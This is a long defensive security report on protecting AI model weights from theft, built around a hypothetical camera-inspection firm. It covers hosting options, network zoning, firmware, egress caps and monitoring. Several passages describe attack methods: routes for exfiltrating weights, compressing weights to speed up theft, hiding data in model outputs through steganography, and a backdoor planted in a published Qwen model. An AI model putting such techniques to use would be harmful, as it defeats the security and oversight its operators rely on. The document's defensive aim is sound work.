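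The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it. It has no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and every restart destroys the encryption keys for its data disk. Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker might physically break into a server. The load balancer has no information about who sent a request, so the attacker can't use it to steer a particular person's requests to the compromised server.

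In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits called Apple's design far better than many existing ones. It also pointed out that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only if it uses the system to run models and not to train them. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware and signing keys. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after logging it, so a version could handle requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it.

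*Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres in 2026. The new servers use NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel processors with TDX, from which the TEE.fail researchers had extracted attestation keys. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the fleet, which should make it harder to pass off a key stolen from another machine as genuine. For components that could leak user data, it requires evidence from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

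Hiding queries from the operator makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic caught distillation campaigns by finding similar requests across hundreds of accounts, which a provider can't do if it can't read requests or link them to accounts. The camera firm would have to choose how much monitoring to give up for its customers' privacy. Hiding queries also wouldn't satisfy a car maker that doesn't allow pictures to leave the building, even encrypted ones.

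### The country that hosts the servers

A cloud data center is subject to the laws of the country it is in. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the risks of building one abroad. The host government may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Its intelligence service may try to steal model weights. A company that has spent heavily on a site finds it hard to leave, which gives the host government leverage in later disputes.

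Data centres can also come under physical attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. Brookings argues for deciding which work can go in which country, without concluding that foreign hosting is unacceptable. It also notes that running models close to users can improve speed.

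The camera firm could host in two countries so that a disaster in one wouldn't stop every production line. But each site needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another place to try to steal them. Two well-guarded copies are still far easier to defend than 10,000. The firm should name the hosting country in each customer's contract, since a factory may be allowed to send pictures to some countries but not others.

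### Withdrawing access and patching

If the firm discovers that a supplier has found a scratch the hosted model misses, it can retrain the model and replace it on its own servers, and every camera then gets answers from the new version. If the weights are in the cameras, the firm has to send 16 gigabytes to each of 10,000 devices, or 160 terabytes in all. Some cameras will be offline, and the supplier's trick will still work on them until they update.

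The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that offline operation can delay patching and oversight. It also recommends being able to wipe lost or stolen devices remotely and revoke their access immediately, but a competent thief will keep the camera offline, so the wipe command won't reach it.

On a customer's site, the firm and the customer can easily assume that the other is doing the patching. The car maker's staff may look after the server's operating system and the firm may look after the model, while nobody updates the accelerator's firmware. The contract should name who is responsible for patching each layer. If updates require a technician's visit, the price should include those visits.

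### What it costs

Buying a server means paying in advance to avoid a monthly bill. If the hardware costs H, the cloud bill it replaces is A per month, and power and upkeep cost L per month, then the purchase pays for itself after:

t = H / (A − L)

A $30,000 server that costs $500 a month to run breaks even after 20 months if it replaces a $2,000 monthly bill, but never breaks even if the bill is $500 or less.

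*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) uses this approach for language models. It puts the hardware cost at $30,000 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and $240,000 for Moonshot's much larger Kimi K2. Its monthly output figures correspond to about 176 hours of use, or roughly eight hours per working day. A factory that runs around the clock could get about four times as much work from the same machine, which would shorten the payback period considerably.

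Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to Chinese open-weight models. The old and new models have different prices, so this figure doesn't show how much Revolut would save by changing only where a model runs.

Computing power is the camera firm's main expense. If a graphics processor takes 210 to 323 milliseconds per image, as in the *INAR-VL* measurements, it can keep up with only three to five cameras that each photograph one part per second. Running all 10,000 cameras at once would take 2,100 to 3,230 graphics processors. Batching images would reduce that number, and a model that returns only a score should be faster than one that writes text, but the expense would still be large. Putting the model in the cameras wouldn't avoid it, because each camera would then need its own accelerator with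 room for 16 gigabytes of weights.

### Splitting the work

The firm could put a small model in each camera and keep the large one on a server. The small model would pass the parts that are obviously good and send the doubtful ones to the server. If it settled 95% of parts, the server would need only a twentieth as many graphics processors, or roughly 105 to 160 for the whole fleet. During an outage, the cameras could keep working and set the doubtful parts aside for a person to check.

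*INAR-VL* describes a more elaborate version for questions about images. A router chooses among four models, some on a local graphics processor and some on a server. It bases the choice on ten features of the question and image, and on the expected delay and energy use of each option. The firm would need to tune such a router on its own parts, since the reported gains apply only to the hardware the researchers tested.

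This design gives a thief less to steal, but the small model becomes a target. A parts supplier who extracts it only needs to find scratches that make it confident enough to pass a part without sending the part to the large model. The firm can counter this by sending the server a random sample of the parts that the cameras pass. If it samples 1%, about 50 of every 5,000 deceptive parts will reach the large model. Some scratches may fool both models, so a person should also inspect a few of the sampled parts.

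The firm can also split a single calculation between the camera and the server. MITRE advises doing the preprocessing in the cloud, where an attacker can't study it, but the camera then has to send the whole image.

The opposite arrangement computes features on the camera and sends only those. This uses less bandwidth, and the customer's picture stays on site. But the camera must hold the first part of the network, which an attacker can study, and the features can still reveal a good deal about the picture. A customer worried about its pictures would still prefer this arrangement, but a firm worried about its model would choose the first.

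### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights leaves the least control to the developer, who can no longer revoke access or monitor use, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes. The developer also loses controls on the model's outputs, such as watermarks and labels. A hosted service can add these, but as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains, anyone running a local copy can leave them out.

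An organisation that runs a published model must therefore supply its own safeguards. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on this subject in October. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the paper warns that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. It recommends that organisations filter inputs, check outputs, restrict access, limit query rates and keep people involved. A hosted model's gateway would provide most of these controls, so a company that downloads a model to save money should budget for rebuilding them.

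The company also has to check that it has the right file. The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper advises checking a cryptographic signature before testing how a model behaves, because tests can miss a hidden change. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a published Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. A particular trigger made the altered model disclose a project's passwords. Checking the signature would reveal that someone had changed the file after publication, but it can't show that the original publisher was honest or careful.

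Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA followed the paper on 1 December with Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training methods for finding and reducing such risks. NVIDIA and Microsoft both do business with firms that run open models, so they have reason to present the risks as manageable. The paper's central claim, that the risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it and not on openness alone, is still reasonable. A model with dangerous biological knowledge, once published, could endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody could recall it, whereas a published defect detector endangers its owner's business.

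### The camera firm's choice

If the camera firm's model leaked, the firm would lose sales and its customers would receive parts with scratches designed to fool the model. That rules out putting the full model in the cameras. Most of the factories it serves have a connection, can wait a second or two for an answer and will let pictures leave the site under contract. For them, the firm should host the large model and put a small one in each camera to handle easy parts and outages. It can then patch the large model centrally and refuse requests from a customer that stops paying.

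The car maker that won't let its pictures leave its site needs a server there. The firm should release the key only to that machine, on a short lease, and accept that a determined owner could still extract the weights. Whether to take the contract depends on how valuable the customer is and how likely it is to attack its supplier. The firm might reasonably trust a large car maker with no plans to sell cameras, and refuse a customer that also owns a competitor.

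If none of the factories had an outside connection, the firm couldn't host the model remotely, but it could connect the cameras in each factory to a local server. With 200 factories of 50 cameras each, a server that received every image would need 11 to 17 graphics processors at the speeds above. If the cameras handled 95% of parts without the server, one processor would be enough. The firm would have 200 copies of the model to protect instead of 10,000.

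The 2% risk for those 200 servers holds only if each is as hard to reach as a camera. Attackers may put more effort into a server, and its owner has unlimited time alone with it. If the chance per server were 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be about 18%, still well below 63%. Besides renewing leases, technicians would have to install updates and collect the sampled images at each site.

The local server doesn't help if the 10,000 cameras are each in a separate workshop, because the firm would need a server for every camera. The firm should sell those workshops only the small model, tell them that this model will miss more defects, and keep the large model for customers it can reach.

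## Dividing the network around a hosted model

A firm that hosts its model doesn't give customers the weights, but its own staff, software and suppliers still use the network where the weights are stored. The camera firm has 500 office workstations, 40 web servers, 20 inference nodes and one deployment host, which loads new versions of the model into the weight store. Each inference node has eight graphics processors, and the total of 160 is enough for the whole fleet if the cameras handle 95% of parts themselves. At first, all these machines share a flat network, which has no internal firewalls, so any machine can try to connect to any other.

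Dividing the network takes six steps. The firm lists every copy of the weights and every route to them, groups its machines by what they need to reach, blocks all connections by default, and then allows the specific connections it has identified. It puts the gateway in front of everything that outsiders use and moves administration onto a separate network. The order matters because a firm that starts with the firewall may guard one copy of the weights and forget another on an engineer's workstation.

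### Finding every copy and every route

RAND's (2024) list of priorities for AI developers begins with gathering the weights onto a few monitored systems with restricted access. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers RAND's advice to a wider range of organisations. RAND's controls for weights include a central inventory of the models in use.

The camera firm knows about the file in the weight store and the copies in the memory of its 20 nodes, but a search would probably find more. Each node may keep the file on its own disk to restart faster. The deployment host may have old versions in a temporary folder, the rented training servers may still hold the original, and an engineer may have copied it to a workstation to find a bug.

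A script can look for these copies by comparing the fingerprint of each large file with the model's. But a copy compressed to one byte per parameter has a different fingerprint and takes up 8 gigabytes instead of 16, so the script should list every file above, say, 2 gigabytes for a person to check.

The firm can delete most of the copies it finds, but it should keep more than one. RAND also tells organisations to back up their weights and store the backups securely. A backup is as useful to a thief as the original unless the firm encrypts it and keeps the key elsewhere.

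Routes to a model are harder to list than copies of it, because many run through systems that have nothing to do with the model. RAND describes how attackers entered the retailer Target's network through its heating and ventilation system, exposing the financial information of 110 million customers. In another case, activists took over hundreds of thousands of security cameras made by Verkada, and in some cases could reach the internal networks of the companies that used them. An intruder could use the cameras in the same way, so Verkada's customers have good reason to put them in their own network segment.

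On its own network, the firm should record all connections to the store, the nodes and the gateway for at least a month. The record will show the expected connections and perhaps some that nobody remembers, such as those from a monitoring program that logs in to every server as an administrator. It may miss a job that runs once a quarter, so the firm should also ask the people who run each system what connects to it.

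Some ways of reaching the store don't involve a network connection to it. If the store runs in a rented cloud account, an administrator of that account can copy its disk. If it runs in the firm's own server room, a technician can remove the disk.

### Four zones

Once it has the list, the firm can group its machines. SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, divides an AI data centre's computing environment into four zones by function. NIST first used this division for supercomputers that run scientific simulations.

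| Zone | What it does in NIST's draft | The camera firm's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Connects to outside networks, checks users' identities and takes in requests | Two of the 40 web servers, which become the gateway |
| Computing | Trains and runs models on accelerators | 20 inference nodes |
| Data storage | Holds datasets and models | Weight store and a backup server |
| Management | Configures, monitors and audits the other zones | Deployment host, an administration host and a log server |

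The firm has to buy the backup server, administration host and log server. The 500 workstations and the other 38 web servers stay outside all four zones, because none of them needs the weight file. An engineer who wants to test the model can send it pictures through the gateway, as a customer would.

According to Guo and Tomlinson, the access zone does much more in an AI data centre than in a supercomputer, which exposes it to greater risk. Its gateway routes requests to the right servers, and it can also filter content and limit how fast each user sends queries. Many of its weaknesses, such as poor authentication or careless configuration, are common to any web service.

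The gateway may also fail to check which records a user is allowed to see. A customer who logs in for camera 4,211 might change one digit in a request and get the results for camera 4,212, which belongs to a competitor. The gateway has confirmed that the customer has a valid account, but not that the account covers camera 4,212. No firewall rule would catch this, because both requests use the same permitted connection.

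The July draft seems to be the latest version. It was the only one listed in NIST's document history in late August, and nothing newer has turned up since comments closed in September. The draft is voluntary for private firms, but according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, government buyers may write a final version into their contracts, as they have done with earlier NIST publications. The draft leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project, so a firm that follows all of it still has to guard against risks such as a technician removing a disk.

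### The rule table

The firm now blocks all connections by default and then decides which to allow. The flat network has 562 machines, including the store, so there are more than 315,000 possible pairs of source and destination. There are too many forbidden pairs to list by hand, but the necessary connections fit in a short table.

This is standard practice outside AI too. SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, includes one called "Deny by Default — Allow by Exception". The software company Cloudaware lists it under the moderate and high levels of FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services.

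| Source | Destination | Purpose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Gateway | Send images and get results | Allow |
| Gateway | Inference nodes | Pass on requests it has checked | Allow |
| Inference nodes | Weight store | Read the model at start-up | Allow |
| Deployment host | Weight store | Add an approved version; maintain the store | Allow |
| Deployment host | Rented training servers | Fetch a newly trained model | Allow during a release |
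| Weight store | Backup server | Save an encrypted copy of each version | Allow |
| Administrators' computers | Administration host | Log in | Allow |
| Administration host | Gateway, nodes, deployment host, backup server, log server | Repairs and updates | Allow |
| Administration host | Servers' management controllers | Restart servers and update firmware | Allow |
| Servers in all four zones | Log server | Record activity | Allow |
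| Gateway | Weight store | None | Block and raise an alarm |
| Workstations | Weight store | None | Block and raise an alarm |
| Inference nodes | Internet | None | Block and raise an alarm |
| Anything else | Anything else | None | Block |

Many firewalls check the rows of such a table in order and apply the first one that matches. The last row would block the connections in the three rows above it anyway, but listing them separately lets the firewall raise an alarm when something attempts one. If the gateway tries to connect to the weight store, either someone has misconfigured the gateway or an intruder is using it.

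Each row lists who may open a connection. Replies come back over the same connection, so the gateway can answer a camera without a rule that lets it open connections to cameras. The weight store can't open a connection to the internet.

A firewall that checks only addresses and ports can't distinguish reading a file from overwriting it, so the store has to give the nodes read-only accounts. Otherwise, an intruder on one node could replace the model for all 20.

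The gateway sits in front of the nodes and is the only machine that cameras can contact. The nodes need no public address and accept requests only from the gateway, refusing even those from the firm's other web servers. If an engineer leaves an old test service running on a node, people outside the firm can't reach it.

To administer the system, staff first log in to the administration host, preferably with a password and a physical security key, and work from there. They maintain the weight store from the deployment host, so the administration host needs no direct path to the store. The extra step is less convenient than logging in directly from a desk and will annoy people during an outage at night. The firm should test the arrangement under those conditions before staff create workarounds.

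Turning on every rule at once could stop production lines. The firm can first run the firewall in a mode that allows everything but records what the new rules would have blocked. After fixing mistakes in the rules, it can enforce them around the weight store, which has the fewest legitimate connections, and then move outward. Each allowed connection should have a named owner and a review date, because temporary exceptions tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed.

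### What the division gains

On the flat network, 561 machines could connect to the weight store. Under the new rules, only the 20 inference nodes and the deployment host can, a 96% reduction. An attacker on one of these machines still needs a valid account or a software flaw to get the file, so the count measures how many machines could be used to attempt a theft, not how likely a theft is.

Suppose an intruder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over each machine in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of taking over at least one machine with a path to the store then falls from 43% to about 2%:

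1 − 0.999⁵⁶¹ ≈ 0.43

1 − 0.999²¹ ≈ 0.02

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and real machines differ. Workstations are probably easier to break into than servers, since people open email attachments on them, so removing them may help more than the calculation suggests. But the inference nodes are also exposed to attack, because they process outsiders' images all day. The calculation also ignores intruders who move from one machine to the next, as most would have to on the divided network.

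### The path that remains

An outside attacker can still start at the gateway, because the gateway has to accept requests. Suppose the attacker takes control of it through a flaw in its software. The attacker can then connect to the nodes but not to the store, and so looks for a second flaw, in the program that answers requests on a node. An attacker who controls a node can read the file from the store, but doesn't need to, because all 16 gigabytes are already in the node's memory.

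An attacker may not need a flaw in the gateway to attack the node. Image formats are complicated, and a malformed file can exploit a bug in the software that decodes it. If the node decodes images, the gateway may pass it a malicious file that looks like an ordinary picture. The firm can instead have the gateway decode each image and send the node only a fixed-size grid of pixel values. An attacker who exploits a bug in the decoder then gains control of the gateway, which doesn't hold the model's weights.

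How much dividing the network helps depends on the attacker. RAND estimated in 2024 that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These estimates suggest that a state would often get through a single layer. A second layer makes the attack harder because the attacker needs two flaws instead of one, and the extra connections give the firm more chances to notice the attack.

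The attacker must then get the weights out of the node, which can't connect to the internet. One way is to disguise them as answers and send them back through the gateway. A cap on outbound traffic would slow this down.

An intruder can take a shorter path by gaining control of an administrator's computer, waiting until the administrator logs in to the administration host, and using that session to reach the deployment host and the store. No firewall rule blocks this, because the list allows every connection involved. The firm can give its few administrators separate laptops used only for administration, and require a second person to approve any session on the deployment host.

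Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval for critical actions such as putting a model into production, mainly so that no one accidentally releases a wrong or unapproved version. The same approval would help if a parts supplier bribed an administrator to install a doctored model.

### Zero trust

The rule table allows or blocks a connection based largely on its source. Under zero trust, an organisation assumes that intruders will get in, and checks every user, device and program on each request, wherever it comes from. Guo and Tomlinson recommend this because firewalls and virtual private networks often can't stop an insider or someone with a stolen password.

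Suppose a contractor plugs a laptop into a spare socket in the computing zone and gives it the address of a node that is away for repair. The firewall treats the laptop as a node and lets it connect to the store. With zero trust, the store also requires proof of identity, which a real node provides using a secret key in its security chip. The laptop doesn't have the key, so the store doesn't send the file.

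The store can also check whether a request makes sense. A node needs one version of the model when it starts, so the store can refuse to send an old version, or hold a second request that arrives ten minutes after the first until someone has looked into it. A zone rule can't do this, because it lets the node connect at any time and request any file on that service.

Guo and Tomlinson say zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised. This may be true of a workstation or the gateway, but not of an inference node. An intruder who controls a node can use its genuine key to pass the store's checks, and already has a copy of the weights in memory. Confidential computing, which the draft recommends alongside zero trust, offers more protection there, provided the intruder can't attack the hardware.

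Zero trust also makes the service that verifies everyone's identity a valuable target. RAND's examples include a 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, through which the Lapsus$ group could access 366 companies. In the Storm-0558 attack, intruders used a stolen cryptographic key to forge login tokens for dozens of organisations.

The zones prevent an intruder from using a forged token for the weight store from an office workstation, because the firewall blocks the connection before the store checks the token. The firm therefore needs both zones and token checks. It should also make sure that the nodes can restart while the identity service is briefly down, or the outage could stop its customers' production lines.

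### Links that bypass the firewall

Servers in an AI cluster often have a second network that ordinary firewall rules don't cover. When many accelerators train one model, they constantly exchange intermediate results, and routing every exchange through the operating system would slow training. Many clusters therefore use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another server's memory without involving that server's operating system in each transfer.

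Guo and Tomlinson describe fast links within a rack, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and between racks, such as InfiniBand. A host firewall, which runs inside a server, normally works through the operating system, so it doesn't inspect traffic on these links. A firm could write careful rules for its ordinary network and still leave every node open to every other node over the fast links.

RDMA has some protection of its own. A program must first make a region of memory available, and the other machine needs a key to access it. But an intruder on one node can look for software that shares too much memory or handles its keys insecurely.

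The network switches therefore have to separate the traffic. InfiniBand can assign machines to partitions that don't exchange traffic, and an Ethernet network that carries RDMA can use separate virtual networks. The firm should keep the gateway off the fast network. A firm that follows security standards may not think to check this, since many were not written for such clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines widely used standards for this kind of gap, including their assumptions about where an organisation can enforce its rules.

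The camera firm can avoid most of the problem because its model fits on one graphics processor. The nodes never need to exchange intermediate results, so the firm can leave the fast network disconnected. A developer whose model is spread over several servers can't disconnect that network, and should treat all the servers that run one copy of the model as a single machine, because an intruder on one may be able to reach the weights on the others.

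### Management controllers

Most data-centre servers also contain a small separate computer called a baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to restart the server, read its temperature or update its firmware without walking to the rack. It runs independently of the main operating system, so it still works when the server has crashed, and the host firewall doesn't protect it.

The controller can also change how the server starts. An intruder who takes it over might start the weight store from another disk and copy any files the firm hasn't encrypted. Guo and Tomlinson add that such an intruder can also tamper with the firmware that starts the server, and that the tampering can survive a new operating system and even a new hard drive.

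The administration host has no direct path to the weight store's files, but it can connect to the store's management controller. The figure of 21 machines omits this route, so the firm's list of routes should include the controller of every server that holds weights.

Flaws in these controllers and other firmware are not rare. Guo and Tomlinson list leaked passwords, insecure interfaces that allow full remote access, and ways to move from the controller to the server. RAND mentions firmware vulnerabilities, revealed by a breach at the hardware maker Gigabyte, that put millions of data-centre servers at risk.

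The firm should give the controllers a separate network that only the administration host can enter. Some servers can send the controller's traffic through the main network port to save a cable, and the firm should turn this option off. It should also block the controllers from connecting to one another. An intruder who controls a node may be able to reach its controller from inside the server and, without this block, could then attack the controllers of the other nodes and the store.

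### Hardware shared with other customers

Network rules can't separate two customers whose programs run on the same server. Cloud companies may divide one accelerator among several customers to keep it busy, and use software to isolate the customers from each other. A virtual machine gives each customer a separate operating system. A container holds a customer's program but uses fewer resources because it shares the host's operating system. A flaw in the software that manages containers can therefore let a customer break out of its container.

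CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. While preparing a container, the toolkit ran a program on the host with administrator rights, and a setting in the customer's container could make that program load extra code. A customer could therefore run malicious code as an administrator of the host and reach other customers' data and models on the same server. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 in July 2025, and operators who couldn't update immediately could turn off the vulnerable step.

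A flaw in a cloud company's own services can have similar effects even when customers don't share an accelerator. RAND cites ChaosDB, which allowed remote takeover of client accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The flaw was in a feature of Azure's Cosmos DB database service. Microsoft disabled the feature and told affected customers to replace their access keys, because anyone who had already copied a key could have kept using it.

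Customers can also affect each other without breaking out. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the operator doesn't clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. They also describe research on Rowhammer attacks, in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that values in neighbouring cells change. On a graphics processor, this can alter a model enough to make it much less accurate. The camera firm's model might then start to pass defective parts.

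The safest arrangement is to rent whole servers, so that no other customer's program runs beside the model. The camera firm can keep 160 graphics processors busy by itself, so it would save little by sharing. A smaller firm that needs half a processor would pay much more for a whole server, and might reasonably share if its model would cost little to replace. In either case, the contract should require the cloud company to clear the graphics processors' memory and check the firmware before a server passes from one customer to another.

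Renting a whole server doesn't protect the weights from the cloud operator. Guo and Tomlinson call this part of a three-way "Trust Dilemma": users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators need protection from malicious code that either might run. The firm can use confidential computing to reduce its dependence on the operator, or buy its own servers and guard them itself.

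### RAND's controls for Security Level 3

The camera firm is aiming for SL3 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, proposes 262 controls for protecting weights at this level. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53 to counter 31 ways of stealing weights that it considers highly feasible. It says organisations can introduce the controls in stages over six to 12 months.

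The separate RAND guide by Hodgson and colleagues gives the main network requirements. Only authorised users should have network access for storing and transferring weights. Organisations should segment the systems that process weights and isolate weight storage from outside access. The camera firm's rule table covers all of this, but the guide also recommends regular vulnerability scans and prompt patching, without which the gateway would become easier to get through over time.

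RAND places network segmentation at a similar point on its separate scale for technical know-how, as opposed to weights. It adds segmentation at the third level, together with controls on insiders and suppliers.

The stated time of six to 12 months may be optimistic. RAND said in May 2024 that developers could introduce its most urgent measures within a year, and that none were in wide use. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify the report. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, making the same claim on the record.

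Both companies have far larger networks than the camera firm, and many more employees who need to work with the weights. Rosen said that protecting them against a state such as China would require isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow the development of new models. Similar restrictions would disrupt the camera firm less, because it releases a new model only occasionally and few of its staff need the weights.

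## Keeping weights from leaving: outbound limits, one-way links and air gaps

An intruder who has taken over one of the camera firm's inference nodes still has to get the model's 16 gigabytes out, hidden in traffic that the firewall allows. The firm can limit how fast data leaves, install links that carry data in only one direction, or remove the outside connection. Each measure makes theft harder but also makes the model less convenient to use.

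### How long a theft takes

An egress cap limits how many bits per second can leave part of a network. If the weights take up S bits, the cap is B bits per second, and a thief can use a share f of the capped traffic without anyone noticing, the time in seconds that the theft takes is:

T = S / (fB)

Suppose the cap is 1 megabit per second and the thief can use all of it, so f = 1. A large language model with 1 terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, takes 8 million seconds (about 93 days) to copy. The camera firm's model takes about 36 hours. Security staff have a fair chance of noticing an intruder within three months, but a thief could copy the firm's model over a weekend.

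A cap on outbound data works even if the defender doesn't know how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. The device that enforces the cap can also be simple. An online comment, *Did you consider using hypervisors with guest OSes or VMs*, describes this as a main advantage, because engineers can make stronger arguments about a simple system than about most other security measures.

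The firm has to put the limiter outside the machines it limits, since an intruder who controls a node could otherwise turn the limiter off. The cap also has to cover every way out, because a thief needs only one uncapped link. The firm's firewall lets all its servers write to a log server, so an intruder could copy the weights into log entries a few kilobytes at a time and collect them there. The servers' management controllers use a separate network, which needs its own cap.

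### What a popular service has to send

A provider can't set the cap below what its customers need. A hosted language model usually sends its answers as streams of tokens. If 10,000 people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second and 4 bytes per token, the service sends:

10,000 × 50 × 4 × 8 = 16 million bits per second

A thief who could use all of that capacity could steal the 1-terabyte model in 5.8 days. If a million people were receiving answers, it would take less than an hour and a half.

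| Outbound cap | What it can carry | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 625,000 text streams | 2.2 hours | 2 minutes |
| 16 Mbit/s | 10,000 text streams | 5.8 days | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 625 text streams | 93 days | 36 hours |
| 4 kbit/s | 500 one-byte results per second | 63 years | 370 days |

The experts whom RAND interviewed for its 2024 study argued heatedly about this kind of limit. Some thought it was extremely useful and could be introduced without much harm to legitimate users, while others thought it was ineffective and would do severe harm. Judging by the table, they may have had different services in mind. A cap can give months of protection to a company whose few hundred researchers use a very large model, but very little to a company with a popular public chatbot.

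The camera firm's model is small and so easy to steal, but its answers need little bandwidth. If the cameras settle 95% of parts themselves, the nodes receive about 500 images a second. Each result can be a one-byte score from 0 to 255, so the nodes need to send only 4,000 bits per second. At that rate, copying the model would take about a year.

To get this protection, the firm would need a small device between the nodes and the gateway that passes one byte per image, up to 500 a second, and discards everything else. Limiting ordinary network traffic wouldn't be enough, because a packet might wrap that byte in 100 bytes of addresses and encryption data. A cap that allowed 100 bytes per answer would let an intruder send out the model in less than four days. The device should also release answers at a steady pace, since an intruder could otherwise send hidden data by varying the delays between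 them.

The thief also couldn't use every bit of those answers. Replacing whole scores with pieces of the weight file would make the cameras reject parts at random, and the factories would complain within minutes. Changing only the last two of the eight bits in each score would shift it by at most 3 points, which people might not notice. In that case f is 0.25, and the theft takes about four years.

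A large provider can also divide its service among several isolated groups of servers, or enclaves, and cap each one's outbound traffic separately. With 10 enclaves handling 1,000 text streams each, an intruder in one enclave would need 58 days to copy out a 1-terabyte weight file. An intruder in all 10 could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 5.8 days, so the provider should monitor the combined traffic too. Each enclave adds another copy of the weights to guard.

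### Compressing the weights before stealing them

A thief can get a model's weights out faster by compressing them first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress a model much further than its owner normally would. An owner who compresses a model to save money needs the smaller version to run efficiently straight away, but a thief can send out a badly damaged version and repair it later with further training.

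Their method splits the weights into short groups and replaces each group with the most similar entry in a codebook, a list of typical groups. For example, eight weights at 16 bits each take 128 bits. With a 256-entry codebook, the thief can instead send an entry's number, which takes only 8 bits, or one bit per weight. The method then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, repeating this up to four times, and adjusts the scale of each group.

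The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small public language model, to 1.15 bits per weight. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The researchers then retrained the model on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% as many as its developer used. The retrained model's accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, was only 1.6% lower than the original's. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the retraining alone can't explain the result.

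Compressing the 1-terabyte model 14-fold cuts the time needed to steal it through a 1-megabit-per-second cap from 93 days to less than a week. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a fixed chance of detecting the theft each day. If that chance is 1%, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 39% to 94%.

The paper also suggests that 100-fold compression or more may be possible for larger models, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers measured how closely the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B matched the originals, and inferred that 160-fold compression might work. A close match is some evidence that the repaired model would perform well, but not proof. They did test the performance of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at about 1.5 bits per weight, after much less retraining. It scored 48.5% on MMLU, against 34% with a leading existing method.

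The camera firm's model is about that size, but it inspects images, so the language-model results may not apply to it. The firm can find out by compressing its own model, retraining it, and checking how many defects it still catches. It should then calculate T from the smallest version that a competitor would want. A provider that already runs its model in compressed form should start from the size of that file, because some of the possible compression has already been done.

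Brown and colleagues also examined three defences: making weights harder to compress, changing them periodically, so that a slow thief is still copying when they change, and adding a watermark. They preferred the watermark because it needed few resources and was reasonably robust. It can help trace a stolen copy, but it doesn't slow the theft.

Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text is generally easier to compress than weights, so a provider can compress its answers and lower the cap. If a program can predict the next token, likely tokens take fewer bits to send. A token with a probability of 1 in 2 needs one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs about ten. At an average of 3 bits per token instead of 32, the 10,000 text streams would fit under a cap of 1.5 megabits per second, and copying 1 terabyte would take 62 days instead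 of 5.8. A gateway outside the capped area would need the same prediction program to turn the bits back into text, but that program could be a small public model.

The same paper proposes that the most capable model shouldn't send text. Users would deal with a weaker gateway model, which would ask the stronger one a few questions and then write the reply. If the gateway model asked ten yes-or-no questions per request, the stronger model would send only 10 million bits a day to handle a million requests. A thief who used all of those bits would need more than 2,000 years to copy 1 terabyte. The disadvantage is that the weaker model has to know what to ask, and users only get text that it can write.

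### Finding weights hidden in answers

Monitoring reduces f, the share of traffic that a thief can use unnoticed. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, the thief controls the server, hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, and collects them through fake customer accounts. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking data, called steganography, is fairly easy with language models because they normally choose each token partly at random. If "big" and "large" are equally likely, a thief can send a 1 by choosing "big" and a 0 by choosing "large", and the sentence still reads normally.

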